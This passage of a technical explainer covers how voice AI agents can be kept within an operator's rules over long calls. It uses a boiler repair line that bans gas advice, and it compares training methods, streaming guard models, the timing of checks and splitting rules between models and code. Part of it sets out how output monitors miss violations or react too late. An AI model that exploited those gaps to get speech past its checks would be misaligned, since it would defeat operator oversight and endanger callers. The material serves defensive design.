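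What the researchers kept in the cache from the start of the call mattered a great deal, partly because models of this kind tend to direct a lot of attention to the first few positions, whatever those contain, and break down without them. When the researchers kept only the first four positions instead of the full prompt, 99 percent of Raon-SpeechChat's calls ended early.

This design is attractive for rules alone, because the prompt stays word for word and is never more than a few seconds back in the context. But an agent that remembers only the last ten seconds can't book an appointment, because it forgets which day the caller asked for.

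### Training a model on its own best behavior

Kim and colleagues wanted a model that could stay coherent without forgetting everything. They noticed that the models performed well in short conversations, so they trained each one to behave late in a call as it does early on. Their method is called self-distillation because the same model provides both the examples and the student. It has four steps:

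1. A frozen copy of the model, the teacher, holds a conversation in five short segments with a simulated user. It restarts before each new segment with its prompt and a summary, as described above.
2. Software discards failed segments and joins the rest into a continuous conversation of about nine minutes.
3. A second copy, the student, processes the whole conversation without restarts or summaries.
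4. At each point, training adjusts the student so that its predictions match the ones the teacher made there with its short, clean history.

The researchers made 400 such conversations for each model and used 360 of them for training. They left the original weights unchanged and trained additional ones, about 0.1 percent of the size of the main network.

The student's error, or loss, is the sum of three parts:

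*L* = *L*(content) + *L*(control) + *L*(hidden)

The content part covers the words the model says, and the control part covers decisions such as when to start speaking or stay silent. Both use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the student's probabilities *p* are from the teacher's probabilities *q*. At each position, it adds up the following over all possible next tokens *w*:

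KL = Σ *q*(*w*) × log [*q*(*w*) / *p*(*w*)]

Suppose the caller pauses, and the teacher assigns a 90 percent probability to staying silent and 10 percent to speaking, while the student assigns 50 percent to each. The divergence is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 with natural logarithms. It would be zero if the student's probabilities matched the teacher's.

Kim and colleagues averaged content and control positions separately because their proportions varied widely between models. Words made up 60 percent of the positions for MiniCPM-o 4.5 but only 17 percent for Raon-SpeechChat, so a single average for Raon-SpeechChat would have mostly reflected silence.

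The hidden part compares the internal numbers that each copy passes to the component that produces the sound. It is the squared difference between the two sets of numbers, divided by the squared size of the teacher's. When the researchers left it out, PersonaPlex's word error rate near the end of 20-minute calls rose from 13 to 20 percent.

### Compressing the older conversation

Training alone helped within ten minutes, about the length of the training conversations, but the models collapsed in longer calls. Kim and colleagues therefore combined training with a compressed memory that they call two-resolution context. It divides the call into pieces of about one second and adds a special "gist token" to the end of each. The gist token learns to summarize that second of conversation and can also draw on the prompt and all the earlier gist tokens.

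The model keeps the last ten seconds or so in full. When a piece gets older than that, the model deletes its contents and keeps only the gist token. At any moment, the model can use:

the full prompt + one gist token for each older second + the last ten seconds in full

Ten minutes into a call, the history is roughly 600 gist tokens and ten seconds of detail. The cache grows 92 to 96 percent more slowly than before. After 20 minutes, Raon-SpeechChat takes 34 milliseconds per step, well within its limit of 80.

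The table shows conversation quality on the same scale of 1 to 5. The researchers didn't run the released models beyond ten minutes.

| Model | As released, minutes 8–10 | Training only, minutes 8–10 | Training and compression, minutes 8–10 | Training only, minutes 18–20 | Training and compression, minutes 18–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonaPlex | 1.3 | 3.0 | 3.8 | Too few replies to score | 3.5 |
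| Raon-SpeechChat | 1.6 | 3.7 | 4.2 | 1.1 | 3.3 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 4.2 | 4.6 | 4.4 | 1.0 | 4.6 |

The method worked well for PersonaPlex and Raon-SpeechChat, which left almost no remarks unanswered after 20 minutes. But Raon-SpeechChat's speech became less clear, reaching a word error rate of 44 percent by the end. MiniCPM-o 4.5's high score is misleading because 77 percent of its calls had ended early by then.

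For MiniCPM-o 4.5, the compressed memory seems to have been part of the problem. The trained model left 35 percent of remarks unanswered in minutes eight to ten when it could use the gist tokens, but only 3 percent when the researchers hid them. They suspected that the student had copied bad behavior from the teacher's longer raw history. Limiting the teacher to 30 seconds of raw history and a summary prevented all early endings through 20 minutes, but the model then remembered less.

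The table shows how many of 100 questions each model answered correctly when the researchers asked about a fact from the start of the session, with only silence in between.

| Model | As released: at once / after 5 min / after 10 min | With compression: at once / after 5 min / after 10 min |
|---|---|---|
| PersonaPlex | 38 / 0 / 0 | 12 / 14 / 7 |
| Raon-SpeechChat | 76 / 74 / 11 | 22 / 14 / 11 |
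| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 85 / 86 / 87 | 53 / 57 / 46 |

With compression, Raon-SpeechChat lost most facts almost immediately. Using a gist token for every half second instead of every second raised its ten-minute score from 11 to 34, but that is still far too low to rely on the model to retain an appointment time or a remark about a strange smell. An operator who uses this kind of compression has to store such facts outside the model.

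The training also changed how the models handled interruptions, probably because the simulated user never interrupted. On a separate benchmark, MiniCPM-o 4.5 responded to 71 percent of interruptions after training, down from 87 percent. When GPT-Live played a caller who did interrupt, 97 percent of MiniCPM-o 4.5's calls ended early within ten minutes, more than before training. For the version with the 30-second teacher, only one call in 30 ended early over 20 minutes.

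Kim and colleagues measured whether the models answered, made sense and kept the same voice, but not whether they followed rules. Their method still suggests a way to train a model to keep following rules. If the teacher's prompt contained the repair line's rules, the student would learn to act in the ninth minute as the teacher does within two minutes of reading them. The student would also learn the teacher's mistakes, so the method can't make a model follow a rule that it breaks from the start. The student can only copy behavior that occurs in the training conversations, so these would need to include callers who ask for repair advice or mention a smell of gas.

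### Thinking while listening or speaking

Text models often write out their reasoning before they answer, which lets them review their instructions. On a call, the caller would hear silence during this step. Several research systems try to do this reasoning while someone is already speaking.

*SHANKS* (Chiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) has a speech model think while the user talks. The software divides the user's speech into four-second pieces. As the user says each new piece, the model writes up to about 320 tokens of private notes on the previous one. The notes can include a decision to interrupt or call a tool.

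In one test, a simulated user explained a solution to a math problem, and the model had to interrupt if the user made a mistake. It interrupted 85 percent of the wrong solutions, compared with 14 percent for a version without thinking. But it also interrupted 31 percent of the correct solutions, and it spoke an average of five seconds after the mistake.

Listening for a gas leak is a similar task, and this false alarm rate would be hard to accept on a repair line. The method may also be too slow. A caller takes about 3.6 seconds to say "Sorry, it just stinks of rotten eggs in here" and would finish before the first four-second piece was complete, leaving the model no time to think while listening. With three-second pieces, the model reacted to mistakes sooner, after 1.6 seconds on average, but interrupted 41 percent of the correct solutions.

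In a second test, users asked for travel information that required several tool calls. The model completed 57 percent of the calls before the user stopped talking, but it rarely retried a call that failed. It fulfilled only 35 percent of requests, compared with 63 percent for a model that waited. A combined version, which started early and then finished in the usual way, reached 62 percent. It wrote 117 tokens between the end of the request and its answer instead of 313, which would save about 2.5 seconds at 80 tokens a second. The repair line could use this approach to look up free slots early, but not to book them.

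Explicit reasoning in such systems also ends too soon to help with some rules. *Liberating LLM Capabilities in Full-Duplex Speech Models* (2026) points out that it stops when the reply begins. The model can plan not to give repair advice, but it can't reconsider halfway through a sentence.

*STITCH* (Chiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead has a model reason while it speaks. The model takes about half a second to generate 39 tokens, which produce two seconds of audio. While that audio plays, it uses most of the remaining second and a half to generate 100 tokens of private reasoning, then produces the next two seconds of audio. One version reasons before it says anything, which would add about 1.25 seconds of silence. Another speaks first and adds no delay.

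Across five sets of math questions, the version that speaks first got 78 percent right, compared with 63 percent for a similar model without reasoning and 79 percent for one that did all its reasoning before speaking. The gap between the two that reason was larger on the hardest set, where the version that speaks first got 57 percent right and the other got 65 percent. Reasoning made little difference on factual questions and open-ended chat.

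Speaking before reasoning did little harm in these tests because the opening words usually just rephrased the question. But a caller on the repair line may ask, "Is it the left valve first?" The model would speak about five words in the first two seconds, enough to answer "Yes, the left one" before it had reasoned at all. Starting with a neutral filler phrase would avoid this.

In *The Silent Thought*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed the written reasoning. A full-duplex model normally produces silence tokens while the caller speaks. Their model, FLAIR, instead feeds a blend of possible words, represented as numbers, back into itself at every step. During training, a second network that sees the whole conversation provides examples of useful blends. This improved scores on seven of eight question-answering tests, by up to six percentage points, and lowered one. Replies started after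 0.39 seconds instead of 0.33. FLAIR leaves no readable notes, so an operator can't check afterwards whether the model considered a rule.

None of these three studies tested whether a model keeps an operator's rule through a long call. Wu and colleagues took two of their tests from VoiceBench. *HEAR Who Said What* (2026) describes other spoken tests in VoiceBench, which cover following strict instructions and refusing harmful requests. Wu and colleagues' main results don't include those tests, which use only single requests.

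More reasoning doesn't always improve rule-following either. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) compared text models with their thinking mode on and off, and found that thinking can make a model follow some instructions less well, even when its average score doesn't show it. The paper advises developers to check each type of instruction separately. For the repair line, that means testing the gas warning by itself, since gains on the other four rules could hide a decline in the most important one.

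## Should speech be checked before or while the caller hears it?

None of these changes to the speaking model guarantees that it will follow a rule, so an operator may also want to check its speech separately. With a blocking check, the software either checks the whole reply before playing any of it or checks and releases one sentence at a time. With a concurrent check, the software plays the reply immediately and cuts it off if the check fails.

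Suppose the repair line's caller asks which valve comes first, and the model breaks the ban on gas advice: "That boiler's quite simple inside. Turn the left valve a quarter turn. Then take off the cover." At 2.5 words a second, the reply lasts 6.8 seconds. The table applies the earlier delay formulas to this reply, assuming that a blocking check takes 0.3 seconds and that a concurrent check stops playback 1.2 seconds after the model has generated enough words to reveal the problem. The cascaded system generates 80 tokens a second, while the full-duplex model generates audio at speaking pace.

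| When the software checks | Added delay, cascaded | Added delay, full-duplex | What the caller hears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole reply before playback | 0.6 s | 7.1 s | None of the reply |
| Each sentence before playback | 0.4 s | 2.3 s | The harmless first sentence |
| During playback | None | None | Cascaded: the first sentence. Full-duplex: the first two |

With the full-duplex model, the caller hears the whole instruction about the valve despite the concurrent check, because the problem isn't clear until the word "valve" and the last three words play before the audio stops. The cascaded system generates the text of that sentence before the first sentence finishes playing, so the check has time to block it. If the reply had begun with "Turn the left valve", the caller would have heard about three words even with the cascaded system.

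Checking speech before the caller hears it therefore adds little delay in a cascaded system. With a full-duplex model, the designer must choose between long delays and the risk that the caller hears the advice.

### How a guard model reads an unfinished reply

Many guard models label only finished replies. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a streaming version that checks a reply as it appears, using two small classifiers added to a language model. One labels the user's request, and the other labels each token of the reply as safe, controversial or unsafe. The guard raises an alarm only after two flagged tokens in a row, so that a single stray label doesn't stop the reply.

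The training data had to show where each unsafe reply became unsafe. The team cut each reply off at every token and had several language models continue from there. They marked a token as the start of the unsafe part if at least 85 percent of the continuations were unsafe and another model judged the text up to that point to be unsafe without any continuation.

*SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that single tokens carry too little meaning for a stable decision. Its guard buffers the reply until a sentence is complete, then checks everything written so far while the main model writes the next sentence. The user sees only sentences that have passed. On one test set, adding partial replies to the complete ones in the guard's training data raised the share of unsafe replies caught within two sentences from 61 to 89 percent.

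Alibaba's *PGuard* (2026) uses a small classifier to compute a risk score from the main model's activations, so it doesn't need a second language model. Some versions also keep a running summary of earlier tokens. PGuard requires access to the model's internals, so an operator could use it with an open model on its own servers but not with GPT-Live.

The checks themselves are fast. SentGuard takes 36 milliseconds per check. In a simulation with replies of 16 short pieces, pausing for every check added 576 milliseconds in total, but running the checks while the model kept writing added only 36. PGuard reduced the output speed of a 122-billion-parameter model by 0.82 to 2.26 percent. But SentGuard's figures don't include the wait for the model to finish its first sentence, and that wait accounts for most of the delay in a full-duplex call.

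### Alarms that come too early or too late

Reading only part of a reply makes a guard slightly less accurate. On a 0-to-100 scale that combines missed violations and false alarms, Qwen3Guard's streaming version scored about two points lower than the version that reads the full reply. In 813 replies where people had marked the first unsafe sentence, the streaming version's first flag fell in that sentence about 86 percent of the time.

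Identifying the sentence where a reply becomes unsafe isn't always precise enough for speech, where a few words matter. In *NExT-Guard*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had people mark the first unsafe token in 300 replies. Qwen3Guard's streaming version tended to stop replies before that token, which the researchers attribute to the guard reacting to keywords. They were promoting a rival guard, but their finding suggests that an agent could be cut off for saying "gas valve" in a proper refusal.

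A guard's verdict may also depend mostly on the question rather than the answer. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) tested this with pairs of replies to the same prompt, one safe and one unsafe. Before corrective training, the guard flagged only the unsafe reply in 13.9 percent of pairs. In the rest, it gave both replies the same verdict, which suggests that it was reacting to the shared prompt. On the repair line, such a guard would block "I can't advise on that" because the caller had asked about valves.

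Other alarms come too late. In an example from *ADTGuard* (2026), a model wrote a series of taunts presented as light-hearted jokes. The risk score rose as the taunts accumulated, but it didn't trigger an alarm until token 105, after the software had released four of them. The 104 tokens before the alarm would take about half a minute to read aloud.

SentGuard caught 90.5 percent of unsafe replies within their first two sentences, averaged over five test sets. It wrongly flagged 7.4 percent of safe replies. On the same sets, Qwen3Guard's streaming version caught an average of about 70 percent of unsafe replies and wrongly flagged 9 percent of safe ones. PGuard raised 86.3 percent of its correct alarms within the first tenth of the reply. This figure excludes the unsafe replies it missed.

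SentGuard and PGuard measured these times from the start of the reply, not from the first unsafe word. So the figures show that the guards catch replies that become harmful early, but not how quickly a guard would react when an agent starts giving advice in its fourth sentence.

A second model can reduce false alarms by rechecking each one. *FreoStream* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) builds this on the smallest streaming Qwen3Guard. When the guard flags a token, the second model predicts how the reply will continue, reasons about the whole reply and classifies it as safe or unsafe. The software blocks the reply only if both models classify it as unsafe. With GPT-4o as the protected model, the share of harmless but sensitive requests that went unanswered fell from 28.4 to 7.2 percent. The share of attacks that succeeded also fell, from 17.2 to 12.5 percent, because the first guard received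 extra training.

The main model keeps writing while the second one reasons. This is a problem on a call because, at 80 tokens a second, 100 tokens of reasoning take 1.25 seconds, enough for the caller to hear three more words. The software could pause the audio after the first alarm and resume it if the second model classifies the alarm as false. The caller would then hear a short gap instead of losing the reply.

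### Would these guards recognize gas advice?

Qwen3Guard probably couldn't enforce the repair line's rule without changes. Its categories cover violence, crime, sexual content, self-harm and similar dangers. "Take off the cover" fits none of them, and most companies would have no reason to forbid it. The published accuracy figures are therefore little help in predicting how well a guard would enforce the rule.

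An operator could instead give a general language model the rule in plain words and ask it to judge each sentence. Yu and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 as a guard without special training. Averaged over the five sets, it caught about 66 percent of unsafe replies within two sentences and wrongly flagged 18 percent of safe ones. It might do better with one narrow rule than with a broad range of harms, but the operator would have to test this with its own examples, including proper refusals that mention valves and covers.

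Ordinary software can enforce a ban on exact wording. *Withholding the Completing Chunk* (2026) describes a filter that holds back the text that would complete a forbidden pattern. It enforces its declared patterns exactly but can't handle paraphrase or context. A ban on "remove the cover" would miss "take the front off" and could block "never remove the cover".

### Guards that take audio

The guards above were developed for text, and PGuard's tests also included images. Yu and colleagues list audio as future work because speech has no explicit sentence boundaries.

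*AudioGuard* (Kang, Fang and Li, 2026) reports the most detailed results for audio. Its guard has two parts that run in parallel. One detects sounds and voices that matter on their own, such as gunfire, a distress scream or a child's voice. The other transcribes the speech and classifies the text. Simple rules then combine the scores, for example to block sexual content in a child's voice. Across seven test sets, AudioGuard was right 87 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent for Google's Gemini 3. It took 1.4 seconds per clip, while Gemini took 3.2.

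AudioGuard is meant to check both the caller's and the agent's speech, and its categories include unauthorized advice. But its tests used recorded clips, and in a live call a 1.4-second check would let three or four words through unless the system held the audio back. Its text classifier also depends on speech recognition. Because the transcript comes from the actual audio, though, a mismatch between a speaking model's text and audio, like the one Raon-SpeechChat showed late in long calls, would not affect it.

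*VoiceSHIELD-Small* (2026) classifies speech as malicious or not in under 100 milliseconds. It uses the speech recognizer's internal representation of the sound, so it doesn't have to wait for a transcript. *OmniGuard* (2025) and *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026) also take audio directly, and they produce explanations of their verdicts in words. These explanations would help an auditor, but they take time to generate.

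### Holding GPT-Live's audio

OpenAI generally prefers to check speech while it plays, but it also explains how to hold speech back until it has been checked. The operator's software receives the audio and its transcript, divides the speech into segments, and plays each segment's original audio only if its text passes the check. The developer has to find the segments by detecting pauses, but a pause may also come in the middle of an answer.

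If the check fails or times out, or the transcript doesn't arrive, the software discards the segment and plays a safe fallback, such as "I can't help with repairs, but I can book you an engineer." If the caller interrupts, the software has to clear the audio waiting to play and ignore any approval that arrives later.

Treating a timed-out check as a failed one keeps unchecked speech from the caller, but a timeout on a harmless segment then has the same effect as a false alarm. If one check in a thousand times out and timeouts are independent, 11 percent of calls with 120 segments will include at least one needless fallback. A longer time limit reduces timeouts but adds silence whenever a check is slow.

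The discarded words stay in the model's conversation context because the model has already generated them, as with speech cut off by an interruption. If the caller then asks, "What do you mean?", the model may explain the advice again or continue with the next step. It may also copy the earlier breach in later replies.

OpenAI advises developers to test how the conversation continues after a segment is discarded. The software could send the model a short instruction such as "The caller did not hear your last answer. Do not give repair advice." This may help, but it doesn't delete the discarded words. In a cascaded system, the operator's software can replace the discarded text with the fallback before the language model writes its next reply.

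### What a vendor offers

Some companies sell these checks as part of their voice platforms. ElevenLabs says its *Guardrails 2.0* checks every response before it reaches the caller. The operator can write its own rules in plain language, which could include the ban on gas advice. When a reply breaks one, the software can end the call, play a preset message or transfer the caller to a person. The ready-made checks for off-topic replies, harmful content and manipulation are off by default, and for now they can only end the call.

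Hanging up on callers is dangerous on a repair line, because a content check that misclassifies talk of an explosion as a threat could disconnect someone reporting a gas leak.

ElevenLabs says its checks add "minimal" delay because they run while the system generates the response, and that "in most cases, users notice no delay at all." This is plausible for a cascaded system that finishes its text early, but the company gives no figures for the delay, how many violations the checks catch, or how often they stop a harmless reply.

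The product also adds instructions to the system prompt to keep the agent focused in long calls, where ElevenLabs says drift is most likely. The company provides no measurements of that effect either. It claims the product "ensures" that an unintended response "never happens", but elsewhere recommends it as one part of a broader compliance strategy.

### The cost of false alarms

A low error rate per segment can still affect many calls. Suppose a guard wrongly stops 0.5 percent of harmless segments, and a call has 120 of them. If the errors are independent:

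chance of at least one false alarm = 1 − 0.995¹²⁰ ≈ 45 percent

To affect only 5 percent of calls, the guard could wrongly stop no more than about one segment in 2,300.

False alarms, like breaches, probably cluster in certain calls. A guard that reacts to the word "gas" might interrupt a call about a boiler so often that the call became unusable, but it would rarely interrupt one about a fuse box.

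*PGuard* reports how often several guards flagged harmless responses in tests on Alpaca, a collection of simple instructions and answers, and WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The table applies the formula above to each rate, treating it as the rate for a single segment of speech.

| Guard | Alpaca responses flagged | Calls with a false alarm at that rate | WildChat responses flagged | Calls with a false alarm at that rate |
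|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, streaming | 0.12% | 13% | 1.94% | 90% |
| Qwen3Guard, full reply | 0.46% | 42% | 3.94% | 99% |
| PGuard, one version | 0.21% | 22% | 4.43% | Over 99% |

These estimates are rough. A complete written response is usually longer than a segment of speech, so it gives a guard more chances to make a mistake, and some WildChat responses may be borderline. But the assumed 0.5 percent lies between the rates for the two collections, so it isn't unreasonably pessimistic.

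A second check also reduces false alarms. In another test on Alpaca, PGuard flagged 0.215 percent of responses, and a slower model that reviewed only those cut the rate to 0.056 percent. By the same formula, the share of calls with a false alarm would fall from 23 to 6.5 percent. The slower model can't catch violations that PGuard missed.

Because violations are rare, even a good guard may raise mostly false alarms. Suppose one segment in 1,000 contains forbidden advice, and the guard catches 90 percent of such segments and wrongly flags 0.5 percent of the rest. Per 1,000 segments, it would raise about 0.9 correct alarms and 5 false ones, so only about 15 percent of alarms would be correct.

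Stopping the speech is still worthwhile if a missed violation does more than about 5.5 times as much harm as a false alarm. Advice to open a live gas appliance could cause an explosion, whereas a false alarm causes a few seconds' delay and an odd change of subject if the software responds with a fallback phrase. A false alarm does much more harm if the software ends the call instead. For a rule such as "speak briefly", one breach does so little harm that stopping the reply would hardly ever be justified.

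### Choosing a check

Checking the whole reply before playing it gives the guard the most context and prevents the caller from hearing any part of a reply that fails. This suits a cascaded system that gives short answers on dangerous subjects. For longer answers, checking and releasing one sentence at a time is the better default, since the caller waits only for the first sentence. But the caller may already have heard a harmless-looking opening when the guard rejects what follows.

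Checking speech while the caller hears it keeps a full-duplex conversation natural, and it is enough when a few forbidden words do little harm or the agent can easily correct them. It is a poor choice for gas advice, where one short sentence can be dangerous.

An operator could also switch methods during a call. The repair line could normally use concurrent checks, then start holding the agent's speech once the caller asks about a repair. A guard that reacts mainly to the question could trigger this switch, even though it is too crude to judge the answer. The switch may come too late with GPT-Live, whose transcript lags behind the caller, and in any system the agent could give advice unprompted, without triggering the switch. None of the guard studies tested this arrangement.

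The emergency message needs different treatment. It has to mention gas, so a keyword-based guard might block it, and holding it for a check would delay it. The operator can approve a recording in advance and let it bypass the guard.

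## Which rules can be moved to a slower model or to code?

Guard models can only stop words that the speaking model has already produced. An operator can also move some of the work, and the rules that apply to it, to a slower model that has time to reason or to ordinary software that a caller can't persuade to break a rule. This works best for rules about actions, because a caller can wait a few seconds for a booking but not for a spoken reply.

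### A fast talker and a slow reasoner

*Agents Thinking Fast and Slow* (Christakopoulou, Mourad and Matarić, 2024) proposes using separate models for an agent's conversation and planning. The "Talker", a speaking model, replies quickly. The "Reasoner", a backend, plans in several steps, calls tools, acts, and updates the agent's record of the task. The paper compares the pair to the fast, intuitive and slow, deliberate thinking that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman described in people, and uses a sleep coach as its example.

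*Thinking While Speaking* (Srinivas et al.) builds on this idea by sending the user's words to both models, the Talker and the Reasoner, at once, so no handoff decision is needed. The Reasoner returns its findings as short notes, which the Talker puts into conversational language. If no note has arrived and the Talker is about to run out of speech, it generates a filler phrase.

In live conversations, the Talker had its first sentence ready after 0.5 to 1 second on average, depending on the task, while the Reasoner took 2.9 to 7.2 seconds. On two sets of factual questions, the Talker's accuracy was at most 6.3 percentage points below the Reasoner's, although the models used as Talkers were small enough to run on a laptop.

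But a rule that only the Reasoner has can't affect the fillers. The Talker produces each filler using only the previous exchange, the user's latest words and what it has already said in this turn. On the repair line, it might say "Thursday should be fine" before the calendar lookup finishes. Srinivas and colleagues used a classifier to compare fillers with the information that followed in conversations about practical tasks. For four of their seven Talkers, 14 to 19 percent of fillers contradicted that information.

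### How a speaking model decides to hand over

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SALMONN-duo*, trained a full-duplex speaking model to ask a backend for help only when it needs it. The model decides whether to ask when it starts to speak. To ask, it produces a special token and then a filler, while the backend reads the conversation so far, works out what the user wants and does the task. Software then inserts the result into the speaking model's input, 100 tokens at a time, and the model puts the answer into its own words.

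To create training examples, the researchers had the underlying text model answer each question three times, then labeled which questions to hand over based on whether it succeeded. The finished system handed over 16 percent of questions in an easy set and 61 percent in a set that required combining several facts. On a set of trivia questions, it handed over 25 percent and answered 80 percent correctly, compared with 67 percent for an earlier version without a backend.

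When the backend's delay grew from 1.5 to 2.5 seconds, SALMONN-duo's accuracy on the trivia questions stayed at about 80 percent. The accuracy of MoshiRAG, which hands almost every factual question to the backend, fell from 85 to 64 percent.

Yu and colleagues also ran simulated customer-service calls for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company, each with written policies. A language model checked whole conversations, and a conversation failed if it contained even one clear violation.

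| Version of SALMONN-duo | Turns handed over | Conversations with no policy violation | Conversations with an invented or misreported fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic training | 48% | 56% | 83% |
| Basic training, every turn handed over | 100% | 68% | 78% |
| Further training that rewards safe replies | 72% | 75% | 62% |
| The same, with a penalty for handovers that used no tool | 63% | 67% | 72% |

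Handing every turn to the backend improved compliance, but about a third of conversations still violated a policy. Further training of the speaking model gave a better result with fewer handovers. A penalty on needless handovers was meant to save money, but compliance fell by eight points. Some of those handovers may have helped the agent follow a policy even though the backend used no tool.

The published percentages are consistent with a test of about 100 conversations, so chance could explain part of a gap of 8 or 12 points. The test had no interruptions or background noise, and the backend received a perfect transcript.

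### GPT-Live's two prompts

GPT-Live divides an agent's instructions and checks between three places, according to OpenAI:

- The speaking model has a short prompt that covers its role, its manner and when to ask for help.
- The backend has a longer prompt with the business rules and the procedure for each task.
- The application, which is the operator's own software, runs the operator's tools, checks permissions and confirmations, and stores the state of the task.

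GPT-Live itself decides when to hand a request to the backend model. OpenAI's *Prompting GPT-Live* tells developers to list what the backend can do and which requests need it, such as "the user asks to change a booking". In ChatGPT, the backend at launch was GPT-5.5, according to Willison (2026). OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) explains that developers can choose their own backend, such as GPT-6 Astra or another company's model. Two agents using GPT-Live may therefore follow their business rules very differently.

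The developer also chooses who runs the backend. If OpenAI runs it, the service passes on the relevant conversation and returns the answer directly to the speaking model. If the operator runs it, GPT-Live sends only a notice that it needs help, without the text of the request. The operator's software must infer the request from the transcript, but it can check, edit or discard a result before the speaking model receives it. It returns results of up to 500 tokens and marks each one as something to say aloud or as background information. GPT-Live paraphrases what it says aloud, so even an approved result may not reach the caller word for word.

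Moving procedures to the backend may also reduce rule drift, because the speaking model then has fewer instructions to follow. Text models in the SEQUOR benchmark lost less accuracy with one rule than with three. The operator can give the backend a new prompt for each stage of a call, which isn't possible with GPT-Live's startup instructions. OpenAI hasn't published measurements of whether this split makes an agent follow its rules for longer.

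### Dividing the repair line's rules

Most of the repair line's rules need to be in more than one place.

| Rule | Speaking model's prompt | Backend's prompt | Application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Say that it is an AI whenever the caller asks | – | Play the opening notice and record whether it finished |
| Action | Never say that a booking is complete until the backend confirms it | Ask the caller to confirm the exact slot before booking | Block bookings without a matching confirmation and changes to other customers' bookings |
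| Content | Give no advice on live gas or electrical repairs | The same ban | – |
| Manner | Speak calmly and briefly | Return short facts | – |
| Standing duty | If the caller mentions or describes a smell of gas, stop and give the emergency number | The same duty, and stop work on the booking | Suspend the booking and play the approved emergency message |

Rules about manner belong mainly with the speaking model because it controls the wording and the sound. The backend can help by keeping its results short, since the speaking model may read all of a long explanation aloud. The AI disclosure rule also belongs with the speaking model, because a caller who asks "Are you a real person?" should get an answer at once.

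The ban on repair advice has to be in both prompts because the speaking model could give advice from its own knowledge, and the backend could include advice in a result that the speaking model then passes on. OpenAI recommends this duplication for safety and privacy limits "wherever they affect what that model may say, ask, or do". It also tells developers to check the two prompts for contradictions. For example, an instruction in the backend prompt to "help the caller describe the fault" might lead the agent to ask someone to look behind the boiler's cover, which the speaking model's ban is supposed to prevent.

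The gas warning has to be in the speaking model's prompt because a handover takes time. Yu and colleagues estimated about two seconds for each call to their backend model, and one task may need several calls. The speaking model can start giving the emergency number immediately. The application can play the approved recording and suspend the booking, but only if it is alerted by a handover or by a separate monitor that follows the call.

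### Why code is the best place for a booking rule

A language model that has a rule in its prompt will probably follow it, whereas a function in the operator's software can make an action impossible. The repair line's booking function could work like this:

1. Identify the caller, for example from a verified booking reference, and stop if the booking belongs to someone else.
2. Look for a stored confirmation of this exact slot, and stop if there isn't one.
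3. Check that the confirmation belongs to the current version of the request, and stop if the caller has since changed it.
4. Make the booking and mark the confirmation as used, so that it can't authorize another one.

If there is no confirmation, the function stops at the second step, even if the speaking model has just told the caller that everything is arranged. It applies the same test on every attempt, however long the call lasts. The function can still contain a programming error, but the operator can look for one before any customer calls. The function must also be the only way to make a booking, because another backend tool that writes directly to the calendar would bypass the check.

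A spoken refusal doesn't stop the backend from acting. If a caller asks to move a neighbor's appointment and the agent says, "I'm sorry, I can't change that," the backend may already have requested the change, because GPT-Live's speech and backend work run separately. OpenAI also warns that an instruction to stop talking about a request doesn't cancel work in progress. It advises developers testing such cases to check both the booking record and the spoken reply.

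The function is only as reliable as the information it reads. The company's records show who owns a booking, so software can apply that part of the rule without interpreting what the caller said. A confirmation is harder to check because something has to decide whether "yes" meant Friday at three. If the backend can store confirmations itself, it can mistakenly record one the caller never gave and then use it to make the booking.

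A safer design lets only the application store confirmations and, as described earlier, counts an answer only after the question has finished playing. A model still interprets the answer, but it can't create a confirmation when the caller has said nothing. For an action that is expensive or hard to reverse, the operator could ask the caller to press a phone key, which is much less likely to be misunderstood.

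The same approach works for other rules with conditions that software can test, such as a limit on refunds or a ban on calling before nine. It doesn't work for the ban on repair advice, because no simple test can identify every sentence that gives advice.

### Requests that never reach the backend

When a caller asks which valve comes first, GPT-Live may answer from general knowledge, because its prompt only tells it to hand requests about appointments to the backend. If only the backend has the ban on repair advice, the ban won't prevent this, because the backend never receives the question.

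Missed handovers can be very common. *Duopra* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested systems on the 100 recorded requests from Full-Duplex-Bench-v3, all of which require at least one tool call. Realtime-Venus-Audio, an open full-duplex system, handed over in only 11 percent of sessions, so even a perfect backend could not have completed more than 11 percent of the requests. The system completed 4.7 percent. With the same backend and a retrained speaking model, completion rose to 44.7 percent. A stronger backend then raised it to 49.3 percent, but that difference wasn't statistically significant.

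The 11 percent figure applies to one model in the researchers' own live setup. In a separate published test, the same model completed 42 percent when it worked offline with tool descriptions in its prompt. Both results suggest that operators should measure how often their speaking model hands work to the backend before they pay for a better one.

Operators can also reduce missed handovers without retraining a model. In *DuplexAgent-RSI*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a coding agent use failures in simulated conversations to revise the instructions and software that connect a speaking model to its backend. After ten rounds, missed handovers fell from 30.3 to 1.3 percent of test conversations, while needless ones rose from 3.9 to 6.6 percent. Every round included these test conversations, so the system may miss more handovers in new conversations.

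Unnecessary handovers are worth accepting for a safety rule, because each one adds a small expense and perhaps a few seconds of delay, while a missed handover can leave the caller with dangerous advice. The repair line's prompt should therefore tell the speaking model to hand over any question about equipment, even if it seems easy.

A simple calculation shows why the speaking model needs the safety rules too. Let *h* be the share of relevant requests that reach the backend, *b* the share of those in which the agent follows the rule, and *s* the share in which the speaking model follows the rule when it answers alone:

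rule followed = *h* × *b* + (1 − *h*) × *s*

The table assumes that *b* is 99 percent, and that *s* is 95 percent with the rule in the speaking model's prompt and 50 percent without it. These values are invented, but the shares of missed handovers come from Shen and colleagues, who measured them before and after their revisions.

| Missed handovers | Rule followed, backend prompt only | Rule followed, both prompts |
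|---|---|---|
| 30.3% | 84.2% | 97.8% |
| 1.3% | 98.4% | 98.9% |

Putting the rule in both prompts helps most when the speaking model often fails to hand over, but it still helps when handovers are reliable. An operator may not know in advance how reliable they will be for an unusual request. None of these studies measured how often a speaking model hands over a report of a gas leak.

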